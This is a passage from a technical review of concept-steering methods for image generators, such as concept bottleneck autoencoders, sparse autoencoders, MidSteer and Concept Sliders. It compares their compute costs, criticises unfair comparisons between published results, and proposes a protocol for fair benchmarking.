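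Even 50 steps take very little time compared with training. The CC takes 8 hours less to train than the CB-AE on this generator, but it can only steer by gradient. Its search probably takes as long as the one in the table, because the CC has the same architecture as the CB-AE's encoder. If so, a user would have to edit about 33 million images before the extra 56 ms per batch used up the 8 hours saved.

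These timings may not carry over to diffusion models. On DDPM, the module runs at roughly 20 of the 50 sampling steps, so a 50-step search at each adds up to about 1,000 gradient steps per image. Kulkarni and colleagues give no inference times for DDPM.

Some methods add no computation to an edit. Gaintseva and colleagues fold MidSteer's correction into the generator's weights, and a Concept Slider can be merged into them once the user has chosen a strength. D-Scope requires much more computation. It needs the original image and a segmentation of the target object before it can generate the edited version, and a user who tries all ten strengths generates 11 images for one edit. This takes little computation with a one-step generator but more with a model like SANA.

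### Sparse autoencoders

Papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly report the amount of training data rather than the training time. The activations that Surkov and colleagues collected from SDXL Turbo would take up about 1 TB per block at 2 bytes per number. Each SAE with 5,120 features has about 13 million parameters, eight times as many as the CB-AE for StyleGAN2. Surkov and colleagues also tried different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features, and they report results for at least seven SAEs per block, or 28 in all. The main text of their paper gives neither the hardware nor the training time.

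Xu and colleagues trained each D-Scope dictionary for 100,000 updates on batches of 4,096 activations, or about 410 million in total. The 150 dictionaries together required 61 billion activations. For the L1 and JumpReLU rules, they also used shorter runs of 20,000 updates to find a sparsity penalty that left a suitable number of features active. Five of these runs take as much training as one full run. TopK doesn't need this search. Their detailed list of training settings doesn't give the hardware or the hours used.

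The CB-SAE starts from an existing SAE, so the compute it requires depends on whether one is available, just as the CB-AE's depends on whether a generator is available. Kulkarni and colleagues trained the CB-SAE for 110,000 updates on batches of 4,096, using one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. They followed the ordinary SAE's training settings, so training both should take roughly twice as many updates. They do not report training hours in the supplement.

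Pruning the SAE adds computation, because Kulkarni and colleagues' steerability score requires at least one steering test for each of the 65,536 features. With UnCLIP, each test produces an image, so scoring the whole dictionary means generating at least 65,536 images. They nonetheless describe both this score and their interpretability score as requiring little computation.

### MidSteer and Concept Sliders

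MidSteer needs no gradient training. For each model, Gaintseva and colleagues use 50,000 samples to compute how its activations vary in general. This one-time step took under 15 minutes for SANA, on hardware they don't specify. Each new pair of concepts requires another 1,000 samples, and they report about one minute per 1,000 prompts on a single H100. At that rate the one-time step would take 50 minutes, so the two timings probably come from different set-ups.

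The best figures for how long Concept Sliders take to train come from Chiu and colleagues, who measured 54 minutes for SDXL and 21 minutes for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Gandikota and colleagues report 500 epochs of training but give no time in the main text. *CASL* trained sliders as a baseline for 1,000 iterations on A100 GPUs and also gives no time.

Chiu and colleagues claim that Text Slider, their own competing method, trains five times faster than Concept Sliders, but that figure applies to SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it is 2.3 times faster and uses more memory (5.68 GB against 3.87 GB). The same Text Slider works on both models, while Concept Sliders requires a separate adapter for each, so training for both takes 9 minutes instead of 75. Text Slider's edits are sometimes weaker. For curly hair on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the CLIP score by only 0.16, compared with 2.13 for Concept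 Sliders, although it did better on smiles.

### How costs grow with the number of concepts

These times can't be used to rank the methods because the V100, A6000 and H100 differ in speed, as do the generators. An hour on an A6000, for example, is not 60 times as much work as a minute on an H100. Comparing how much more compute each method needs as a user adds concepts is safer.

Compute time grows fastest for sliders as concepts are added, because each concept needs its own training run. At 54 minutes each, 100 sliders for SDXL would take about 90 hours on an A6000. MidSteer also needs a separate calculation for each pair of concepts, but 100 pairs would take about 100 minutes on an H100 after the shared calculation. A CB-AE or CC learns all its concepts in one training run, and adding one later requires another run.

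Most of the computation for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes into training it, whether the user wants one concept or a thousand. That is a lot of computation for a single edit, such as adding a smile. An SAE makes more sense for a team that expects to look for many concepts in the same generator, or for anyone who can download one that is already trained.

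## Comparing two methods fairly

Kulkarni and colleagues report that their methods steer about 25% better on average than earlier work, by which they mean percentage points. On the plain GAN trained on CelebA, for example, 47.1% of direct interventions with their concept bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE) succeeded, compared with 25.6% for the CBGM, the jointly trained bottleneck of Ismail and colleagues. That is a gain of 21.5 points, or 84% in relative terms. But the two success rates come from different experiments, so it is hard to know how much of the gain is due to the method.

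### The CB-AE and the concept controller against the CBGM

Scores for single concepts are available for five of the eight face concepts. These are the results for GANs trained on CelebA, including the concept controller (CC):

| Concept | CBGM | CB-AE, direct | CB-AE, gradient | CC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High cheekbones | 9.8% | 48.1% | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| Male | 53.7% | 35.0% | 72.3% | 54.8% |
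| Mouth open | 8.2% | 51.3% | 81.3% | 78.5% |
| Smiling | 25.8% | 64.5% | 67.3% | 53.8% |
| Wavy hair | 30.5% | 27.6% | 38.1% | 23.4% |
| Average | 25.6% | 45.3% | 65.0% | 52.3% |

The CBGM beats direct interventions with the CB-AE by almost 19 points on "male" and by 3 on "wavy hair". It also beats the CC on "wavy hair" and roughly ties with it on "male". Only the CB-AE with gradient steering beats the CBGM on all five concepts.

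The CB-AE's lead with direct interventions therefore comes from the other three concepts, where it is about 40 points ahead. The CBGM was unusually weak on two of these. In Ismail and colleagues' own tests, the conditional generator ACGAN scored higher than the CBGM on "mouth open" (13.5%) and "high cheekbones" (11.8%). Testing only "male" and "wavy hair" would have reversed the conclusion, with an average of 42% for the CBGM and 31% for direct interventions with the CB-AE.

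For diffusion models, the CB-AE is ahead on each of the five concepts, with an average of 28% against 13% for the CBGM.

### What differed between the experiments

Kulkarni and colleagues copied the CBGM's scores from the original paper because the CBGM's code did not reproduce them. If their own run scored lower, using the published scores favored the CBGM. Reporting both sets of scores would have shown readers how much the CBGM's score varies between runs.

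Ismail and colleagues also evaluated their images with concept classifiers they trained themselves, while Kulkarni and colleagues used a vision transformer. Ismail and colleagues' results give some idea of how much the test can affect the scores. Their GAN averaged 25.6% across the five concepts in the table. In a separate experiment on five attributes, which used "attribute-independent classifiers", turning on one concept at a time succeeded 29.3% of the time. The five attributes may not match the five concepts in the table, so the classifiers may not explain the whole 3.7-point difference.

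The methods also used different generators, which is partly unavoidable because a CBGM has to train its own. Each method therefore started from a different set of faces. Steering a face toward a smile is easier when the generator makes many half-smiles than when it makes only stern faces, even if a classifier labels all the starting faces "not smiling".

If a researcher picks neutral faces from the original images, the CB-AE's reconstruction errors alone may push some of them across the classifier's threshold. Picking the faces from reconstructed but unedited images avoids this. A CBGM doesn't have this problem because its unedited images have already passed through the bottleneck.

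Finally, the overall averages cover different tasks. Kulkarni and colleagues averaged over 16 targets, turning each of the eight concepts on and off, while Ismail and colleagues only turned concepts on. The effect of this difference on the face results is unknown, but it can be large. In the molecular tests described earlier, the bottleneck with ten balanced concepts would score 32.0% if the average included only turning concepts on, as for the CBGM, and 39.7% if it also included turning them off, as for the CB-AE.

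These differences could together explain a gap of 10 points or more, but probably not the gaps of about 40 points on "smiling" and "mouth open". The CB-AE very likely steers those two concepts better. The evidence for an average advantage of 20 to 25 points is much weaker.

The number of concepts changed at once can also reverse a ranking. When Ismail and colleagues turned on one concept, the CBGM scored 29.3% and ACGAN 7.5%. ACGAN led by 40.6% to 32.9% with four concepts and by 55.0% to 36.0% with five. Correlations between concepts may explain this. Smiles, open mouths and high cheekbones often appear together in the training photographs, so a conditional generator may be better at drawing a face with all three than a face with only one.

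### Image quality measured on different faces

Kulkarni and colleagues' main table lists steerability from the CelebA GAN next to FID from StyleGAN2 on CelebA-HQ, so a reader could easily assume that one model achieved both.

The FID scores themselves look similar, at 9.1 for a CBGM and 9.52 for a CB-AE, but each needs to be compared with the same kind of generator without a bottleneck:

| Method, both with StyleGAN2 | Dataset | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck | Increase |
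| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBGM | CelebA, 64 × 64 pixels | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| CBGM | CUB, 128 × 128 pixels | 16.4 | 16.7 | 0.3 |
| CB-AE | CelebA-HQ, 256 × 256 pixels | 7.66 | 9.52 | 1.86 |

The CB-AE makes FID 24% worse, while the CBGM makes it 1% to 2% worse. The CB-AE would be expected to do worse because its generator is frozen and can't adapt to the bottleneck, as the CBGM's jointly trained generator can. But the CB-AE also had a harder task, because its images have 16 times as many pixels as the CBGM's faces and so have more fine detail to lose. A fair test would use the same dataset and resolution for both methods.

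The CC has no such drawback until a user steers. Users who only occasionally edit images may care more about this than about a few points of steerability.

### CoCo-Bot against the CB-AE

Kim and colleagues did run the competing method themselves when they tested CoCo-Bot, their energy-based bottleneck. They generated 5,000 images with each method from the same latent seeds, which is better practice than copying scores. But their run of the CB-AE, which they call "CC-AE", got a much lower concept accuracy than the original paper reports:

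| | CB-AE, original paper | CB-AE, rerun | CoCo-Bot, paper | CoCo-Bot, poster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA-HQ, concept accuracy | 86.04% | 74.38% | 75.70% | 75.70% |
| CelebA-HQ, FID | 9.52 | 9.77 | 9.74 | 6.47 |
| CUB, concept accuracy | – | 75.56% | – | 82.42% |
| CUB, FID | – | 8.37 | – | 5.37 |

On CelebA-HQ, CoCo-Bot is 1.3 points more accurate than the rerun and 10.3 points less accurate than the original. Compared with the rerun, it gets about one more concept right in every nine or ten faces.

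We know of two differences in how the CB-AE's scores of 86.04% and 74.38% were obtained. They come from separate training runs, and Kim and colleagues define concept accuracy differently, as mentioned earlier, by scoring images against the intended combination of concepts.

The definition alone could explain the whole gap. Suppose the intended combination differs from the original face on two of the eight concepts. If 40% of those changes succeed, as in Kulkarni and colleagues' direct interventions, and the other six concepts match 86% of the time, the expected score is

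(2 × 0.40 + 6 × 0.86) / 8 = 74.5%

This is almost exactly the rerun's score, but the match may be a coincidence, since Kim and colleagues don't say how many concepts they changed. The formula gives 80% for one changed concept and 69% for three.

Other possible causes include a weaker labeller, a stricter evaluator and less tuning of the CB-AE. Scoring the rerun under the original definition would help separate these from the effect of the definition. If the score reached about 86%, the definition would be responsible, but if it stayed near 74%, the problem would lie in the training or the labels.

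CoCo-Bot's FID on CelebA-HQ is also puzzling. It was 9.74 in the July 2025 paper, the same as the CB-AE's, but 6.47 on the workshop poster by Kim and colleagues, which is 3.3 better than the CB-AE's. The poster doesn't explain the change. CoCo-Bot's accuracy and both of the CB-AE's scores stayed the same to two decimal places.

Retraining CoCo-Bot would normally have changed its accuracy at least slightly. With 5,000 images and eight concepts there are 40,000 labels, so four different answers are enough to change the second decimal. Perhaps Kim and colleagues recalculated only the FID, after correcting a mistake or changing how they sampled the images. They may also have used more images, which tends to lower FID. In that case they should have recalculated the CB-AE's score too.

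The new FID is also lower than the 7.66 that Kulkarni and colleagues measured for StyleGAN2 on CelebA-HQ without any module. CoCo-Bot could choose latents whose images match the reference set better than those from random latents, but that would be a surprising benefit from a method designed for steering. Measuring plain StyleGAN2's FID in the same way would show whether CoCo-Bot improves on it.

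In the abstract of their September 2025 revision, which renamed the method EnCoBo, Kim and colleagues claim better interventions but only "competitive" image quality. The poster's CUB results, with a 6.9-point lead in accuracy, are more impressive than those on faces. However, neither the first paper nor the poster reports how often edits succeed on images that lack the target concept, so CoCo-Bot has no score to compare with the CB-AE's steerability.

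### One protocol for two bottleneck methods

*Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* comes closer to a fair test because it compares a trained-in bottleneck, a concept controller and an ordinary conditional generator under one protocol. The researchers used a graph variational autoencoder, which turns a latent into a list of atoms and the bonds between them. They trained it on QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 organic molecules with at most nine non-hydrogen atoms.

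They tested each method on lists of 10 and 35 concepts, with one version of each list chosen for balanced concepts and another for concepts that are also uncorrelated. On the 10 balanced concepts, as described earlier, the bottleneck added the target more often than the controller but preserved the other concepts less well. These are the results for the other three lists:

| Concept list | Method | Added | Others unchanged | Removed | Others unchanged |
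| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 uncorrelated | Conditional generator | 25.1% | 75.3% | 43.8% | 71.5% |
| 10 uncorrelated | Bottleneck | 32.5% | 62.9% | 56.7% | 57.5% |
| 10 uncorrelated | Controller | 20.0% | 67.7% | 45.2% | 62.8% |
| 35 balanced | Conditional generator | 15.4% | 79.2% | 27.4% | 78.0% |
| 35 balanced | Bottleneck | 17.8% | 71.4% | 27.3% | 71.2% |
| 35 balanced | Controller | 19.0% | 67.8% | 35.5% | 65.2% |
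| 35 uncorrelated | Conditional generator | 15.1% | 79.0% | 44.6% | 78.3% |
| 35 uncorrelated | Bottleneck | 13.5% | 72.7% | 32.0% | 78.2% |
| 35 uncorrelated | Controller | 13.3% | 70.7% | 41.8% | 69.1% |

With 10 concepts, the bottleneck is clearly better than the controller at changing the target. With 35, the two are about equally good at adding concepts, since they differ by less than the controller's standard deviation across four runs (1.6 to 1.9 points). With the longer concept lists, the controller is 8 to 10 points better at removing concepts.

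The conditional generator, the simplest method, scores highest on all four measures for the 35 uncorrelated concepts, although its lead over the bottleneck in preserving the other concepts during removal is negligible. On CelebA, by contrast, conditional generators did much worse than the CBGM on single concepts.

Success and preservation also trade off against each other, so comparing each method at one setting can be misleading. The researchers ran the controller with two limits, ε, on how far each coordinate of the latent could move. For adding one of the 10 balanced concepts, the results were:

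| Method | Target added | Others unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller, ε = 0.2 | 13.3% | 77.7% |
| Conditional generator | 16.1% | 78.2% |
| Controller, ε = 0.5 | 18.8% | 66.7% |
| Bottleneck | 32.0% | 54.8% |

With the smaller limit, the controller is slightly worse than the conditional generator on both measures. Raising the limit to 0.5 increases success by 5.6 points and lowers preservation by 11 points. If that trend were linear, the controller would add about 25% of targets when its preservation fell to the bottleneck's 54.8%, and the bottleneck's lead in success would shrink from 13 points to about 7. Two settings are too few to establish a trend, but the estimate shows why a score at one strength isn't enough to compare the methods.

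There are good reasons to think that these rankings may not carry over to images:

- A generated molecule can be chemically invalid, which counts as a failed edit. Only 74% of the plain generator's random molecules were valid. Image generators have no equivalent of this failure.
- The decoder has to choose definite atoms and bonds, so a small change to the latent may do nothing or break a ring. A face can smile slightly more.
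- The controller predicted 64% to 77% of the molecular concepts correctly. The CB-AE's encoder, which has the same architecture as the controller for images, reached 86% on CelebA-HQ faces.
- The bottleneck used a simple network to predict concepts, without the CBGM's paired embeddings for "present" and "absent". The researchers suspect that concept leakage held it back.

The comparison is still useful because it rules out some explanations that the image comparisons leave open. Classifier errors don't affect the scores, and the same people tested all the methods. Even here, the best method depends on the length of the list, the direction of the edit and how much the user minds side effects.

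### Why simple baselines matter

Research on language models gives another reason to choose baselines carefully. Xu and colleagues point to two benchmarks from 2025. On SAEBench, which tests sparse autoencoders (SAEs), better reconstruction and sparsity scores don't reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks. AxBench tests concept detection and steering, and in the paper that introduced it, simple baselines, including changing the prompt, outperformed SAEs.

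A paper that compares a new SAE only with older SAEs could miss that all of them are worse than a method that takes a few minutes to set up, even if each version improves on the last. For image generators, the simple baselines are a difference of means and, if the model accepts text, a new prompt. As the D-Scope results showed, a new prompt can match the target very well but change much more of the surrounding picture. Including a prompt baseline therefore helps show what steering is useful for.

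A method can also look worse than it is if researchers use it badly. Xu and colleagues cite *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025), which separates features that respond to a concept from features that produce it. In their own image experiments on SANA-Sprint, changing the rule for selecting features from direct to contrastive retrieval raised the 15 dictionaries' average share of Oracle Dense's target gain from 56% to 79%.

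The choice of rule mattered much less on Nitro, where the averages were 69% and 62%. The choice of dictionary also mattered, with individual dictionaries ranging from 66% to 86% on SANA-Sprint under contrastive retrieval. A team that tries 15 dictionaries and reports the best one should give the baseline a similar number of attempts.

### Putting all three families on one generator

Most published comparisons cover one or two families of methods. Kulkarni and colleagues compare bottlenecks with other bottlenecks, as do Kim and colleagues. Xu and colleagues compare SAE features with a dense direction on the same generators, but they don't test a bottleneck, and their dense direction has an advantage because it uses the target image. The RIEBench experiments described earlier compare SAE features with single neurons and activation steering on SDXL Turbo, also without a bottleneck.

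Comparing two methods by linking their results through a shared competitor can be unreliable. For example, *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* and Martínez-García and colleagues both report improved steerability, but these claims don't show which method is better or whether either would beat a fitted direction. Even when the method and dataset have the same names, results can differ, as with the CB-AE's two accuracy scores of 86% and 74%.

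StyleGAN2 trained on CelebA-HQ would be a practical model for testing all three families. The CB-AE, the CC and CoCo-Bot already work with it. A difference of means could use the same labelled latents, and an SAE could learn from the mapping network's outputs, which are much smaller than the activations of a large text-to-image model. The results might not carry over to large text-to-image models, so a second test should use one.

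### A protocol for a fair comparison

The comparisons above suggest what researchers should keep equal:

| Keep equal | How to do it |
| --- | --- |
| Generator | Use one frozen generator for every post-hoc method. Give a jointly trained bottleneck the same architecture, data and training length, and compare its FID with the same generator without a bottleneck. |
| Concepts | Use one list and leave out concepts that people can't label consistently. Test adding and removing separately, and test edits to several concepts at once. |
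| Latents | Start every post-hoc method from the same latents. For a module that rebuilds them, also run the module without an edit and count how many labels change. |
| Label budget | Allow the same labelled images for training modules, fitting directions and choosing SAE features. Count the labels behind any ready-made classifier. |
| Evaluator | Use one classifier that no method used during training, and have people check it on edited images from each method. |
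| Tuning effort | Allow each method the same number of trial runs or GPU-hours, using latents kept out of the final test. |
| Side effects | Set a limit on unwanted changes before looking at the results. |

Methods with the same label budget can use their labels differently. With 300 labelled faces, one team might train a classifier to label more images for a CB-AE, while another computes a difference of means directly from the faces. An SAE can learn its dictionary without labels and use the 300 faces only to choose features. The test would then measure how well each method uses the information available to it.

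Tuning effort is harder to equalise because the methods need different amounts of compute. Ten trial runs of a CB-AE on StyleGAN2 take 140 GPU-hours, while trying ten layers for a fitted direction takes very little. A limit on the number of runs favours methods that use more compute per run, and a limit on GPU-hours does the opposite. Reporting results under both limits would let readers use the one that matches their situation.

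The strengths of different methods have no common unit. A CB-AE mixes old and new concept values, a CC limits the change to each coordinate, and a fitted direction or SAE feature uses a multiplier. Researchers should therefore run each method at several strengths and compare success at the same level of side effects. Here are invented results for adding a smile:

| Strength | Method A: smile added | Method A: other concepts changed | Method B: smile added | Method B: other concepts changed |
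| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Medium | 40% | 5% | 35% | 9% |
| High | 55% | 14% | 60% | 20% |

Which method is better depends on how much the user allows other concepts to change. If at most 5% of them may change, method A adds a smile to 40% of faces and method B to about 22%, an estimate interpolated between B's first two settings. A user who allows 20% may still prefer B, which looks better at full strength. Publishing the whole table instead of a single score lets both users choose.

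The side-effect limit should also cover identity for faces, or changes outside the target area for other pictures, using the measures described earlier.

Using the same latents also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose two methods each edit the same 1,000 neutral faces. Both succeed on 280, only method A succeeds on 120, only method B succeeds on 80, and both fail on 520, so A's success rate is 40% and B's is 36%. With separate samples of 1,000 faces, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, so a gap of 4 points could well be due to chance. With the same faces, the difference depends only on the 200 faces where one method succeeds and the other fails. The standard error falls to about 1.4 points, which makes the gap nearly three times the standard error.

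This calculation covers only the choice of faces. A CB-AE retrained from a different random start could steer better or worse, and testing more faces with one trained copy can't measure that. In the molecular experiments, the controller's success at adding one of the 10 uncorrelated concepts had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over four runs. Researchers should therefore train each module several times and report the spread, particularly when claiming a lead of only a few points.
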